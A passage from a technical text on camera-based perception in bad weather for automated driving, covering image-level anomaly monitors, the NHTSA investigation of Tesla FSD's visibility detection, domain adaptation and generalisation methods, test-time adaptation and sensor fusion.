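Researchers measured all of these losses by comparing a model's output with hand-drawn labels. A vehicle in traffic has no such labels, so it cannot measure whether fog has lowered its mIoU. An image-level monitor instead compares the current image with information that developers stored about the training images. It gives the whole frame one anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

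### From an image to an alarm

Raw pixels are hard to compare because turning the camera by a fraction of a degree changes almost every value while the scene stays the same. The monitor therefore starts with a feature extractor, a trained network that converts the image into a vector f of several hundred numbers or more. This can be a separate network or the perception model itself, with f read from an inner layer. Before deployment, developers run the extractor on the training images and fit a statistical model to the resulting vectors. On the road, the monitor computes the vector for each new frame and scores how poorly it fits that model.

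The extractor limits what the monitor can detect. If two images produce the same vector, they cannot be distinguished at any later step. Many networks learn to ignore brightness and colour because these rarely matter for naming an object. Other features respond strongly to them. For example, the average output of the batch-normalised channel in the earlier example would drop to nearly zero after dark, which is easy to measure.

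Developers can set the threshold without any unfamiliar images. They score familiar images held out of training and choose a value that only 5% of those images exceed, or 25 of the 500 images in the Cityscapes validation set. A camera records many frames a second, so a usable monitor needs a far lower false alarm rate, and 500 images are too few to establish a rate that low. The rate also holds only as long as the streets resemble those in the validation set.

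### Distance from the training images

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector lies from the average training vector, relative to how much each feature normally varies. With μ as the mean of the training vectors and Σ as their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, the squared distance is

D²(f) = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

For two uncorrelated features with zero mean and variances of 1 and 0.04, the formula becomes D² = f₁²/1 + f₂²/0.04. The first feature might vary with the amount of greenery in the image, which differs a lot from street to street, and the second with contrast, which hardly changes in a training set without fog. The points (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) are both at an ordinary distance of about 1.41 from the mean. But D² is 1 + 25 = 26 for (1, 1) and about 2 for (1.41, 0), because a contrast of 1 is five standard deviations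 from the mean. If the features follow a bell curve, 37% of training images have a D² above 2, while only about two in a million have a D² above 26.

A single mean and covariance describe one cloud of points. Suppose half of the training images lie around −3 on some feature and the other half around +3, each group with a variance of 1. The overall mean is 0, so D² would rate an image at 0 as perfectly familiar, although hardly any training image is there. A Gaussian mixture model describes the training vectors as K overlapping clouds, each with its own mean μₖ, covariance Σₖ and share πₖ of the data:

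p(f) = Σₖ πₖ N(f; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here N is the normal density, and the anomaly score is −log p(f). In the example, the density at 0 is about 45 times lower than at either centre. With only one cloud, the score is D²/2 plus a constant, so it ranks images in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance.

Both methods need a good estimate of the covariance, which is difficult to get with long vectors. For 768 features, a covariance matrix has 295,296 separate entries, and Cityscapes has 2,975 training images. If a mixture divides them into four equal clouds, each has about 744 images. Because this is fewer than the number of features, each cloud's covariance matrix has no inverse unless developers simplify it, for example by ignoring correlations.

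The nearest-neighbour distance avoids this estimate. It is the distance from f to the k-th closest training vector f₍ₖ₎:

dₖ(f) = ‖f − f₍ₖ₎‖

This is ordinary distance, not scaled by variance, but it can still separate the two points above. The training vectors spread out along the first axis, so (1.41, 0) has close neighbours and (1, 1) has none. The monitor must store all the training vectors and search them for every frame, which is easy with 2,975 images but much harder with the millions that a manufacturer might collect. The value of k also matters, because with k = 1 a single odd training image makes everything near it look familiar.

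### Rebuilding the image and estimating its likelihood

Some monitors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. Developers train it only on familiar images, so it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor scores each image x by the squared difference between it and its reconstruction x̂, ‖x − x̂‖².

Fog can lower an autoencoder's reconstruction error, making a foggy image look more familiar than a clear one. Autoencoders usually reproduce smooth areas well and lose fine detail, so most of the error comes from detail. Fog reduces the contrast of that detail. The densest synthetic fog leaves 37% of the contrast at 50 metres, so the squared error from detail at that distance falls to 0.37², or about 14% of its value in clear air. An alarm for unusually low errors would catch this, but would also go off for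 an empty road under a plain sky. Giving the autoencoder a longer code doesn't help, because it then learns to copy almost any image.

Likelihood monitors estimate the probability density p(x) of an image, usually with a variational autoencoder or a normalising flow, and treat images with low values as unfamiliar. Nalisnick and colleagues described the best-known failure of this method in 2019. A flow they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The house-number photographs are smoother, so each pixel is easier to predict from its neighbours.

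An image can also have high density without being typical. A standard normal distribution with 768 dimensions is densest at the centre, but the squared distance of a random draw from the centre averages 768 with a standard deviation of only 39, so practically no draws land near the centre. An image that the flow maps to the centre gets the best possible score even though the training set contains nothing like it.

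Likelihood regret corrects for some of this by refitting part of the variational autoencoder to the current image and measuring how much the likelihood improves. Simple images score well both before and after refitting, so their simplicity no longer gives them an advantage. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 comparison by Hell and colleagues in which likelihood regret detected low-level shifts better than a plain variational autoencoder. The monitor has to repeat the refitting for every frame, which is a heavy load for a computer in a vehicle.

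### Features from vision foundation models

Keser and colleagues also estimate densities, but for feature vectors instead of pixels. The vectors come from four vision foundation models, which they leave unchanged. CLIP was trained on pairs of images and captions, DINO and DINOv2 on images alone, and Grounding DINO to detect objects described in text. The monitor uses only the models' image features and needs no access to the perception model. It learns the distribution of these features in the Cityscapes training images, and the validation images serve as familiar test cases.

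Their most successful density model is a normalising flow called Real-NVP. It learns a reversible function g that turns the training vectors into a standard normal distribution, in which densities are easy to calculate:

p(f) = N(g(f); 0, I) · |det J|

J is the matrix of derivatives of g, and its determinant accounts for how much g stretches or compresses the space around f. In the two-feature example, g could leave the first feature alone and multiply the second by 5, so that both have a variance of 1. The point (1, 1) becomes (1, 5), whose squared length is 26, the same as the squared Mahalanobis distance of the original point. Real-NVP lets the stretching vary from place to place. Each layer splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, keeps x₁, and changes x₂ to x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁), where s and t are small neural networks. Because x₁ is unchanged, the step can be undone, and the logarithm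 of the determinant is the sum of the values of s.

The results below give the share of shifted images that the monitor misses when 5% of familiar images trigger an alarm. Keser and colleagues call this FPR95, but the definition introduced earlier does the reverse, fixing the share of unfamiliar samples caught and measuring the rate of false alarms. A lower value is better under both definitions.

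| Test images | Grounding DINO (Swin-B), flow | Grounding DINO (Swin-B), Gaussian mixture | CLIP (RN50x64), flow | DINOv2 (ViT-G/14), flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, light synthetic fog | 36% | 79% | 67% | 83% |
| Cityscapes, dense synthetic fog | 0% | 17% | 21% | 54% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5% | 26% | 47% | 80% |
| Synthetic rain | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% |
| ACDC fog | 8% | 16% | 4% | 46% |
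| ACDC night | 2% | 10% | 23% | 31% |
| ACDC rain | 35% | 60% | 22% | 58% |
| ACDC snow | 4% | 24% | 3% | 28% |

Light fog and real rain are the hardest to detect. Synthetic rain is easier, which Keser and colleagues attribute to the artefacts it puts on the lens, whereas real rain changes the scene. Wet streets under a grey sky may also look much like the overcast days in Cityscapes.

DINOv2 misses the most images under nearly every condition, likely because its training rewards giving the same features to differently coloured and blurred versions of one picture. This consistency is useful for perception but makes a monitor less effective, because a monitor needs features that change with the weather.

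The ACDC results probably overstate how well every monitor in the table detects bad weather. The ACDC images come from Switzerland, so a monitor trained on Cityscapes may react to unfamiliar streets or a different camera as much as to the weather. Testing it on ACDC's clear-weather images would show how often it raises an alarm without fog or snow, but the main results leave those images out. The synthetic fog test isolates the effect of weather better because it uses the same streets as the familiar set.

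Keser and colleagues also compared their monitor with seven older methods that use values from inside a segmentation model. Energy, which combines the model's raw class scores into one number, did no better than chance on dense synthetic fog, with an AUROC of 0.49. GradNorm measures how strongly the network's weights would change if training pushed the softmax values towards equality. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 and missed only 6% of the foggy images. A monitor with access to the perception model's weights can therefore detect dense fog without a foundation model.

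Pretraining on broader data did not always help. In tests by Keser and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with a Gaussian mixture missed 28% of foggy images after pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 47% after foundation-model pretraining. The order reversed for Swin-B with a flow, which missed 35% with ImageNet pretraining and 0% with Grounding DINO. They tested 19 networks from the four model families with five ways of modelling the features. The best combination stands out partly because they could compare all of them on the test images, whereas a developer has to choose one before knowing which shift will occur.

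The same monitor also responds to unknown objects. The flow on Grounding DINO features missed 16% of the images from LostAndFound and 2% of Cityscapes images into which a generative model had painted objects. Replacing the flow with a Gaussian mixture raised the miss rate on the Cityscapes images to 58%. Generated objects may leave subtle traces in the pixels, so the 2% may not hold for real objects. Because the monitor gives one score for the whole image, it also can't show where an object is, or whether an object or the weather caused the alarm.

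### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

A perception model can still perform well on unusual images. The best combination above flags 92% of the foggy ACDC images, yet the REIN segmentation model of Shapiro and colleagues, which was never trained on those images, does better on foggy ACDC streets than on clear ones. Slowing down for those alarms would gain little. At night, the monitor flags 98% of the images and REIN does far worse than in clear weather, so an alarm is justified.

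The fog alarm could be worth having with a different perception model. BiSeNetV2, one of the fast models Leta and colleagues tested, lost about 15 points in dense synthetic fog. A monitor with its own feature extractor gives the same score whichever model is running, because the score depends only on the image. Keser and colleagues consider this an advantage, since manufacturers often buy perception software whose inner layers they cannot access. However, the score does not measure how well that software performs in fog.

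Perception models also make mistakes on familiar images. For example, a segmentation model can label a distant pedestrian in a green coat as vegetation. An image-level monitor does not raise an alert in this case, because nothing about the image as a whole is unusual.

Keser and colleagues tested how closely their score follows segmentation errors. They trained three DeepLabv3+ models on Cityscapes, ran them on IDD, a dataset of Indian roads, and kept only the images that the monitor rated most similar to Cityscapes.

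| IDD images kept | ResNet-50, mIoU | ResNet-101, mIoU | MobileNetV3, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

All three models improve at every step, so the score does carry information about errors, but the gain is modest. Discarding three quarters of the images raises mIoU by 4 to 6 points and average per-class accuracy by only 1 to 2 points. The ResNet-50 model still scores below 50% mIoU on the quarter that looks most like its training data. A vehicle that relied on this score would reject many images that the model handles about as well as the accepted ones.

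Other monitors predict the perception model's error directly. Developers run the trained perception model on labelled images that it did not train on and record a quality score q for each one, such as the intersection over union (IoU). They then train a second model h to estimate q from the perception model's features or outputs f, for example by minimising the average of (h(f) − q)². Such a monitor can avoid raising an alarm in fog that does not harm the perception model's performance, and can raise one in a familiar scene where the model performs poorly.

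The error predictor, however, needs labelled examples of failure and must be retrained whenever the perception model changes. If all its training examples come from daytime, a night image is unfamiliar to it too, and it may predict a high IoU when the real one is low. An image-level monitor is useful alongside it because a high anomaly score indicates that the predicted error is unreliable.

Using the perception model's own confidence takes less computation than an error predictor, but it is a weak substitute when image statistics change. Softmax confidence was unreliable at night both in the SHIFT simulator and on BDD100K. In tests by Keser and colleagues, entropy, a measure of how evenly the softmax values are spread, reached an AUROC of only 0.64 on dense fog, so averaging pixel uncertainty over an image is not a dependable way to detect a change in the whole image.

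### Evidence from successive frames

Fog and darkness last for many frames, while a passing reflection may affect only one, so a monitor can combine scores over time. Suppose familiar frames have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fog raises the mean to 1. With a threshold that 5% of familiar frames exceed, a single foggy frame triggers an alarm only 26% of the time. The average of 16 independent frames has a standard deviation of only 0.25, so a lower threshold gives the same false alarm rate and detects the fog 99% of the time.

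Successive video frames show nearly the same street, so their scores are far from independent. A street that scores high for some harmless reason will score high in all of them. If every pair of the 16 scores has a correlation of 0.5, averaging raises the detection rate only from 26% to 39%. Frames taken further apart are less alike and add more information, but collecting them takes longer.

The cumulative sum is a common alternative to a fixed window. After each frame with score aₜ, the monitor updates a running total:

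Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + aₜ − c)

The method raises an alarm when the total S exceeds a limit h. With c = 0.5, S falls back towards zero in clear weather because the average score is below c. In fog, S grows by about 0.5 per frame, so a limit of 5 gives an alarm after roughly ten foggy frames. The method also accumulates small changes that never exceed a single-frame threshold, so it suits gradual changes such as a slow sunset.

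Waiting is more dangerous when visibility drops suddenly. A car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres every second, and low sun can fill the camera image as soon as the car comes over a hill. Each second the monitor spends collecting frames also leaves one second less for a driver who has to take over. Developers can run a fast test with a high threshold alongside a slower one with a low threshold, but the two tests together produce more false alarms than either alone.

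### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), in cars already on the road, detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. The driver must supervise it and remains responsible. The failures NHTSA describes are alleged, and the agency has not concluded that a defect exists.

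NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each car had FSD engaged when it entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian. The agency estimated that about 2.41 million vehicles had the system.

When NHTSA closed this first stage on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, still with one death. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), traces the monitor to mid-2021, when Tesla was moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone and introduced a "degradation detection system" through a software update. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In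 additional crashes that NHTSA found through Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weak result for a remedy, since the other six crashes would have been unchanged and the three might still have happened. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or in which vehicles.

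Nine crashes are too few to show how often the monitor fails, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many times it gave a timely warning. NHTSA also believes Tesla may have under-reported crashes, because the company told the agency that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them consistently.

NHTSA therefore upgraded the case to an engineering analysis to assess whether the system can detect degradation and alert the driver with enough time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). In *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, Chakraborty (2026) cites a Reuters report that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, and notes that the agency must complete such an analysis before it can seek a recall.

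In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several concern the parts of a monitor described above. Tesla has to state its classification thresholds, its counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases, and the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust. These requests suggest that Tesla trained a classifier on named conditions, unlike Keser and colleagues, who model only what is familiar. Such a classifier can be accurate for the conditions on its list, but it has not been trained on conditions its developers did not think of.

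NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it first comes into view, how soon an alert follows, and how long after the alert the system disengages. It asks about changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed cases, as raising a detection threshold does.

Even a correct detection helps only if the driver notices the warning. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked for the reasons and any tests of how this affected drivers. The request leaves out conditions that the car can deal with by itself, such as general rain (with wipers) and darkness (with headlights). The investigation therefore covers a narrower range of shifts than the research does. In the SHIFT experiments,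 darkness was the most damaging condition for camera models trained only on clear days.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, the company asked for more time, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including those about the individual crashes, the driver alerts and reducing false detections. The answer to the question about thresholds and error counts was still due on 12 August.

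The full answers may never become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that an earlier reply was entirely confidential, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) sought the same protection for data on eight of the reported incidents. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way. News coverage since mid-September had reported neither a recall nor a public reply from Tesla.

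## Making perception hold up under changed conditions

An alarm about fog or darkness does not make the perception model more accurate. To improve its output, developers can change the model or add sensors that these conditions affect less. Tamang and colleagues classify methods for changing a model by the data each method needs from the new domain. Transfer learning uses labelled data, domain adaptation uses unlabelled data, and domain generalisation uses none. Test-time adaptation also needs no labels, but it starts only once the vehicle is on the road.

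### Retraining with labels

Labelling images from the new conditions is the most direct remedy. In Xu's experiment, 5,000 labelled night images recovered most of the performance the detector had lost without them. But labelling is slow. At the Cityscapes rate of an hour and a half per image, the 1,600 training images in ACDC would take 2,400 hours, and night images probably take longer because annotators can't see some of the outlines.

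Leta and colleagues designed LiDSeg to make the best use of such labels in a model small enough for a vehicle. It adds a second branch to an existing segmentation network. In the first stage of training, this branch receives Cityscapes images with synthetic fog and learns to produce features from which a decoder can rebuild the clear image. This stage requires pairs of images that differ only in the weather, which real recordings can't provide. In the second stage, the developers remove the decoder and continue training on labelled ACDC images.

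With the added branch, dense synthetic fog lowers mIoU by only 2.5 to 2.8 points, less than a fifth of the loss without it. On the ACDC test images, one version reaches 75.1%, about the same as HRNet-W48, a larger network that also learned from labels. The LiDSeg models have between 5 and 40 million parameters and run in real time on a computer board built for vehicles and robots. Cleaning up each image before segmenting it is an alternative, but Leta and colleagues point out that this adds delay and can smooth away details the segmentation model needs.

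### Self-training on unlabelled images

Most domain adaptation for segmentation now relies on self-training, in which a network learns from its own answers on the new domain. *Balanced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation* (2025) sets out the usual loop, with two copies of the same network called the student and the teacher:

1. The student segments a labelled image, for instance from Cityscapes, and the loss Lˢ measures its errors against the human labels.
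2. The teacher segments an unlabelled image from the new domain, such as a night street. At each pixel, the class with the highest softmax value becomes the pseudo-label.
3. A weight q expresses how far to trust these pseudo-labels. It can be the share of pixels whose highest softmax value exceeds a threshold τ.
4. The student segments an altered version of the night image, and Lᵀ measures how far it departs from the pseudo-labels. Training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce L = Lˢ + q·Lᵀ.
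5. The teacher's weights φ move slightly towards the student's: φ ← αφ + (1 − α)θ.

With α = 0.999, a typical value, the teacher's original weights still make up about 37% of the average after 1,000 steps. The teacher therefore changes slowly, and a few bad updates to the student hardly affect the pseudo-labels. *VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025) sets τ to 0.968. If 40% of the pixels in a night image pass that threshold, q is 0.4, and the whole image counts for less than a confidently labelled one. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a stricter and more common rule that discards every pixel below the threshold.

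Step 4 alters the image because the student would learn little from one it already segments the same way as the teacher. One common method cuts objects out of a labelled daytime image and pastes them, with their labels, into the night image. Another hides about 70% of the image patches, so the student has to infer a hidden wheel from the visible part of the car.

DAFormer, which Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool introduced in 2022, combined this loop with a transformer. It also selected images with rare classes more often, raised the learning rate slowly at the start of training, and penalised features that drifted too far from those of a network pretrained on ImageNet. Its successor HRDA added high-resolution crops to a coarser view of a larger area, and MIC added the hidden patches.

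Foundation models required changes to this recipe. DAFormer's penalty on drifting features uses labels, so it works only on the labelled domain. Earlier work had also found that it harms foundation models. Englert and Dubbelman replaced it with a comparison against DINOv2 features, which needs no labels and works on both domains. Their model scored 68.7% in the transfer from Cityscapes to Dark Zurich, a set of night-time street images, compared with 60.2% for MIC. The two models differ in both architecture and pretraining, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of DINOv2 alone.

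The main weakness of self-training is that the student learns the teacher's confident mistakes. If the teacher labels an unlit pavement as road with a softmax value of 0.99, the label passes any reasonable threshold. This is a risk at night, when softmax confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Such errors may explain why DAFormer's IoU on ACDC is only 58.4% for road, normally one of the easiest classes. HRDA reaches 88.3% in the same comparison, published in *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025).

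### When adaptation is worth the effort

Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, asked whether adaptation still helps a model that starts from DINOv2. They used Cityscapes as the new domain and varied the labelled data:

| Labelled training data | No adaptation, mIoU | With adaptation, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| One synthetic dataset | 71.8% | 79.8% |
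| Three synthetic datasets | 79.7% | 81.5% |
| BDD100K | 77.7% | 80.3% |
| BDD100K, Mapillary Vistas and ACDC | 83.0% | 82.7% |

The benefit shrinks as the labelled data become more varied, and disappears with three real datasets. Adding more unlabelled images made little difference. A simpler method, which generates all pseudo-labels once and then trains a new model on them, reached only 73.6% in the first row, so much of the gain there comes from continuously updating the teacher.

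Adaptation protected against a poor choice of training data. When Englert and colleagues exchanged one of the three synthetic datasets for another, the model without adaptation lost 3.8 points and the adapted one lost 0.7. With the three real datasets and adaptation, the model scored 84.7% using only 186 labelled Cityscapes images, the same as with all 2,975.

Englert and colleagues conclude that adaptation is a fallback for large domain gaps and not a key technology for automated driving. Their experiments support this for clear daytime streets in Germany, which are an easy target for a model trained on three varied datasets. They don't show that adaptation is just as dispensable for night or snow.

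### Generalising without images from the new domain

The simplest form of domain generalisation is augmentation, which randomly changes the brightness, colour, blur or noise of training images and keeps their labels. Its value depends on how the model is trained. Wei and colleagues trained DINOv2-Large on Cityscapes and tested it on ACDC validation images. When training changed all the weights, an augmentation called PASTA raised mIoU from 68.9% to 71.2%. PASTA made almost no difference when the pretrained weights stayed fixed, with scores of 71.5% without it and 71.4% with it.

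RobustNet, which Choi and colleagues introduced in 2021, acts on features instead of images. Let F hold the values of each channel at N positions in an image, after subtraction of each channel's mean. The covariance matrix

Σ = FFᵀ/N

records which channels rise and fall together. Some of these patterns come from the lighting, as when an orange lamp raises several colour-sensitive channels at once. Whitening removes them by pushing the off-diagonal entries of Σ towards zero. But other patterns describe the objects themselves, and full whitening would remove those too. RobustNet therefore compares each training image with a recoloured and blurred copy, marks the entries of Σ that differ most between the two, and penalises only those:

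L = ‖M ⊙ Σ‖₁

M is 1 for marked entries and 0 elsewhere. The method can suppress only the variation that the recolouring and blurring imitate, and neither closely reproduces how a street looks at night.

Rein, the method behind the REIN model that Shapiro and colleagues used, keeps a foundation model's weights fixed and adds a small correction to the features each layer outputs, f′ = f + Rein(f). It computes the correction by comparing each image feature with about a hundred learned vectors. For DINOv2-Large, Rein trains 3 million parameters in the backbone instead of 304 million.

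In the ACDC validation test, the updated version, Rein-G, scored 71.9%, only 0.4 points more than the same backbone with no correction. Pretraining evidently accounted for most of this score. Training all 304 million parameters gave a worse result, probably because the 2,975 street images were enough to overwrite useful features but too few to replace them. The pattern varies between backbones. With CLIP, Rein-G scored 7.4 points more than the fixed model, while with EVA02, another foundation model, training all the weights was better than Rein-G.

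*Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) combines fixed CLIP and DINOv2 models in a method called SIFR, and compares it with earlier methods. All learned segmentation from Cityscapes, without ACDC images:

| Method | Backbone type | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNet (2021) | ResNet | 64.3% | 56.0% | 49.8% | 24.3% |
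| CMFormer (2024) | Transformer | 77.8% | 67.6% | 64.3% | 33.7% |
| REIN (2024) | Foundation model | 79.5% | 72.5% | 70.6% | 55.9% |
| SIFR (2026) | Two foundation models | 83.7% | 74.2% | 75.3% | 57.9% |

Night scores more than doubled in five years, but most of that gain came with the switch to foundation models, and SIFR adds only 2 points to REIN. The 2025 survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* describes generalisation with foundation models as strong but still at an early stage.

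Foundation models also handle some kinds of image corruption poorly. Wei and colleagues tested Rein-G on Cityscapes images with artificial corruptions at the highest severity. Under Gaussian noise it scored 6.2%, compared with 27.2% for HGFormer, an older transformer method. Averaged over all 16 corruptions, the two scored almost the same, at 60.0% and 59.4%. Cameras amplify noise in the dark, so a model with a good average may still perform poorly at night.

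### Cityscapes to ACDC

The three uses of data are easier to compare on a single transfer. All the models below learned from Cityscapes images or started from networks developed for them, except possibly HRNet-W48, for which the source gives no further training details. The scores are for the ACDC test images, with all four conditions pooled. Most come from Wei and colleagues, and the last two come from Leta and colleagues. The score for HeuSCM, a self-training method built on HRDA, comes from *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026).

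| Method | Backbone | ACDC training images | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGFormer | Transformer | None | 67.2% |
| Rein-G | Foundation model, not specified | None | 77.6% |
| DAFormer | MiT-B5, ImageNet pretraining | Unlabelled | 55.4% |
| HRDA | MiT-B5, ImageNet pretraining | Unlabelled | 68.0% |
| MIC | MiT-B5, ImageNet pretraining | Unlabelled | 70.4% |
| HeuSCM | HRDA network | Unlabelled | 72.9% |
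| Rein-A | DINOv2-Large | Unlabelled | 77.7% |
| LiDSeg | PIDNet with added branch | Labelled | 75.1% |
| HRNet-W48 | HRNet-W48 | Labelled | 75.0% |

The backbone matters more here than access to ACDC. Rein-G had no ACDC images and still beat two smaller models that learned from ACDC labels. Rein-A, the version of Rein that adapts by self-training, seems to gain only 0.1 points from its unlabelled ACDC images. The gap between the two versions is larger on the validation images, where Rein-A scored 76.9% in a tuning experiment and the best Rein-G model scored 72.5%. Adaptation could therefore add almost nothing in this transfer, or more than 4 points.

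The night scores conflict as well. Wei and colleagues report 70.6% for Rein-G at night, almost 15 points above REIN's score in the SIFR comparison, yet HGFormer's scores are identical in both papers. One possible reason is that the SIFR comparison mixes test and validation results. Shapiro and colleagues measured 57.8% for REIN on the validation night images, close to its score in the SIFR comparison.

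"None" in the table refers only to ACDC. Meta's researchers assembled DINOv2's 142 million pretraining images partly by searching for pictures similar to those in existing datasets, including Cityscapes. These images very likely include wet, snowy and dark streets. A high score on ACDC therefore shows that the model works in those conditions, but not that it would work in conditions missing from its pretraining images. The large models also need far more computation than LiDSeg, which matters for a vehicle that must process many frames a second.

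### Adapting during the drive

Offline adaptation requires someone to collect images from the new domain first. Test-time adaptation is meant for changes that nobody prepared for. Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes the model's predictions more decisive by reducing their entropy:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the softmax value for class k. A pixel with values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an entropy of 1.03, and one with 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 has an entropy of 0.39. Tent normalises with the mean and standard deviation of the current images, which corrects the kind of mismatch in the earlier batch-normalisation example. It then lowers the average entropy by adjusting only the scale γ and offset β of each normalisation layer. Keeping the other weights fixed limits the damage a bad update can do.

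The entropy doesn't depend on whether the favoured class is correct, so if the model gives a wet pavement at dusk a softmax value of 0.6 for road, Tent's update tends to raise that value. The same γ and β apply everywhere in the image, so the change also affects other pavements, and the next update starts from the altered model. A model that labels every pixel "road" with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value.

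CoTTA, from Wang, Fink and colleagues in 2022, adds three safeguards. A slowly changing teacher supplies the pseudo-labels, as in offline self-training. The teacher averages its predictions over several altered copies of an image, which makes them less sensitive to accidental details. Finally, after each update, a random selection of weights returns to its original values:

θ ← m ⊙ θ₀ + (1 − m) ⊙ θ

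θ₀ holds the original weights, and each entry of m is 1 with a small probability r and 0 otherwise. If r is 0.01, each weight returns to its original value once every 100 updates on average, so it can't drift indefinitely. The restoration also removes some useful adaptation.

Long drives make these safeguards necessary. At ten updates a second, an hour of driving produces 36,000 updates, nearly as many as the 40,000 steps in Englert and Dubbelman's entire training run. Offline self-training includes human labels at every step, but a vehicle adapting on the road usually has none to correct it. Its images are also repetitive, and during an hour on a motorway without pedestrians, the entropy objective does nothing to preserve the model's ability to recognise them.

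Wang, Fink and colleagues ran models through ACDC's four conditions ten times in a row. Tent's scores declined with repetition and fell below those of the unadapted model, while CoTTA's remained above them. In 2023, Press and colleagues tested image classifiers on much longer sequences and found that nearly all the adaptation methods they tried, including ones designed to prevent collapse, eventually did worse than no adaptation. Resetting the model at regular intervals matched or beat the more elaborate methods. Sun and colleagues found a milder decline in SHIFT, where the adapted model didn't regain its daytime accuracy after the night.

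A manufacturer can test an offline-adapted model before sending it to vehicles. With test-time adaptation, each vehicle would soon have its own untested weights. Regular resets and a limit on the size of updates reduce this problem, but the vehicle still has no labels for checking whether the latest update helped.

### What other sensors add

None of these methods can restore detail the camera didn't record. Other sensors can supply some of it, because they measure different things.

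Automotive radar usually works at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller, so the waves pass through with little loss. Radar works without daylight and measures distance and relative speed directly, but it measures direction poorly. With an angular resolution of 1.5 degrees, it can separate two objects 100 metres away by direction alone only if they are at least about 2.6 metres apart. Guardrails and tunnel walls produce false echoes, and a stationary car can be hard to distinguish from a metal sign or bridge. Wet snow on the sensor cover and heavy rain both weaken the signal.

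LiDAR also works in the dark and locates objects much more precisely than radar, but its light crosses the fog twice. In the fog model above, fog reduces an object's contrast in a camera image to e^(−kd) of its clear-air value at distance d, and the strength of a returning LiDAR pulse to e^(−2kd). With k = 0.02 and an object at 50 metres, 37% of the contrast and 14% of the pulse strength remain, if fog weakens both kinds of light equally. The comparison isn't exact, because LiDAR can detect very weak pulses, but it shows why LiDAR doesn't solve the problem of fog. Droplets, snowflakes and spray also reflect pulses, which appear as points in empty air.

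Thermal cameras record the heat that objects emit, so a pedestrian in a dark coat stands out against a cool road, and oncoming headlights don't blind the sensor. On a hot day, however, the road and the pedestrian may have nearly the same temperature. Thermal images are usually less detailed than ordinary ones and don't show the colour of a traffic light. Ordinary glass blocks thermal radiation, so the camera can't be mounted behind the windscreen.

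### When sensors disagree

If two sensors give different distances, the standard method weights each measurement by the inverse of its variance:

d = (d₁/σ₁² + d₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose a camera places a car at 60 metres with a standard deviation of 6 metres, and radar places it at 50 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The combined estimate is 50.1 metres, so the camera's error has little effect. But if the camera model is overconfident in fog and also reports a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the combined estimate is 55 metres. Weighting sensors by their reported uncertainty works only if that uncertainty is right, and a low-level shift can make it wrong.

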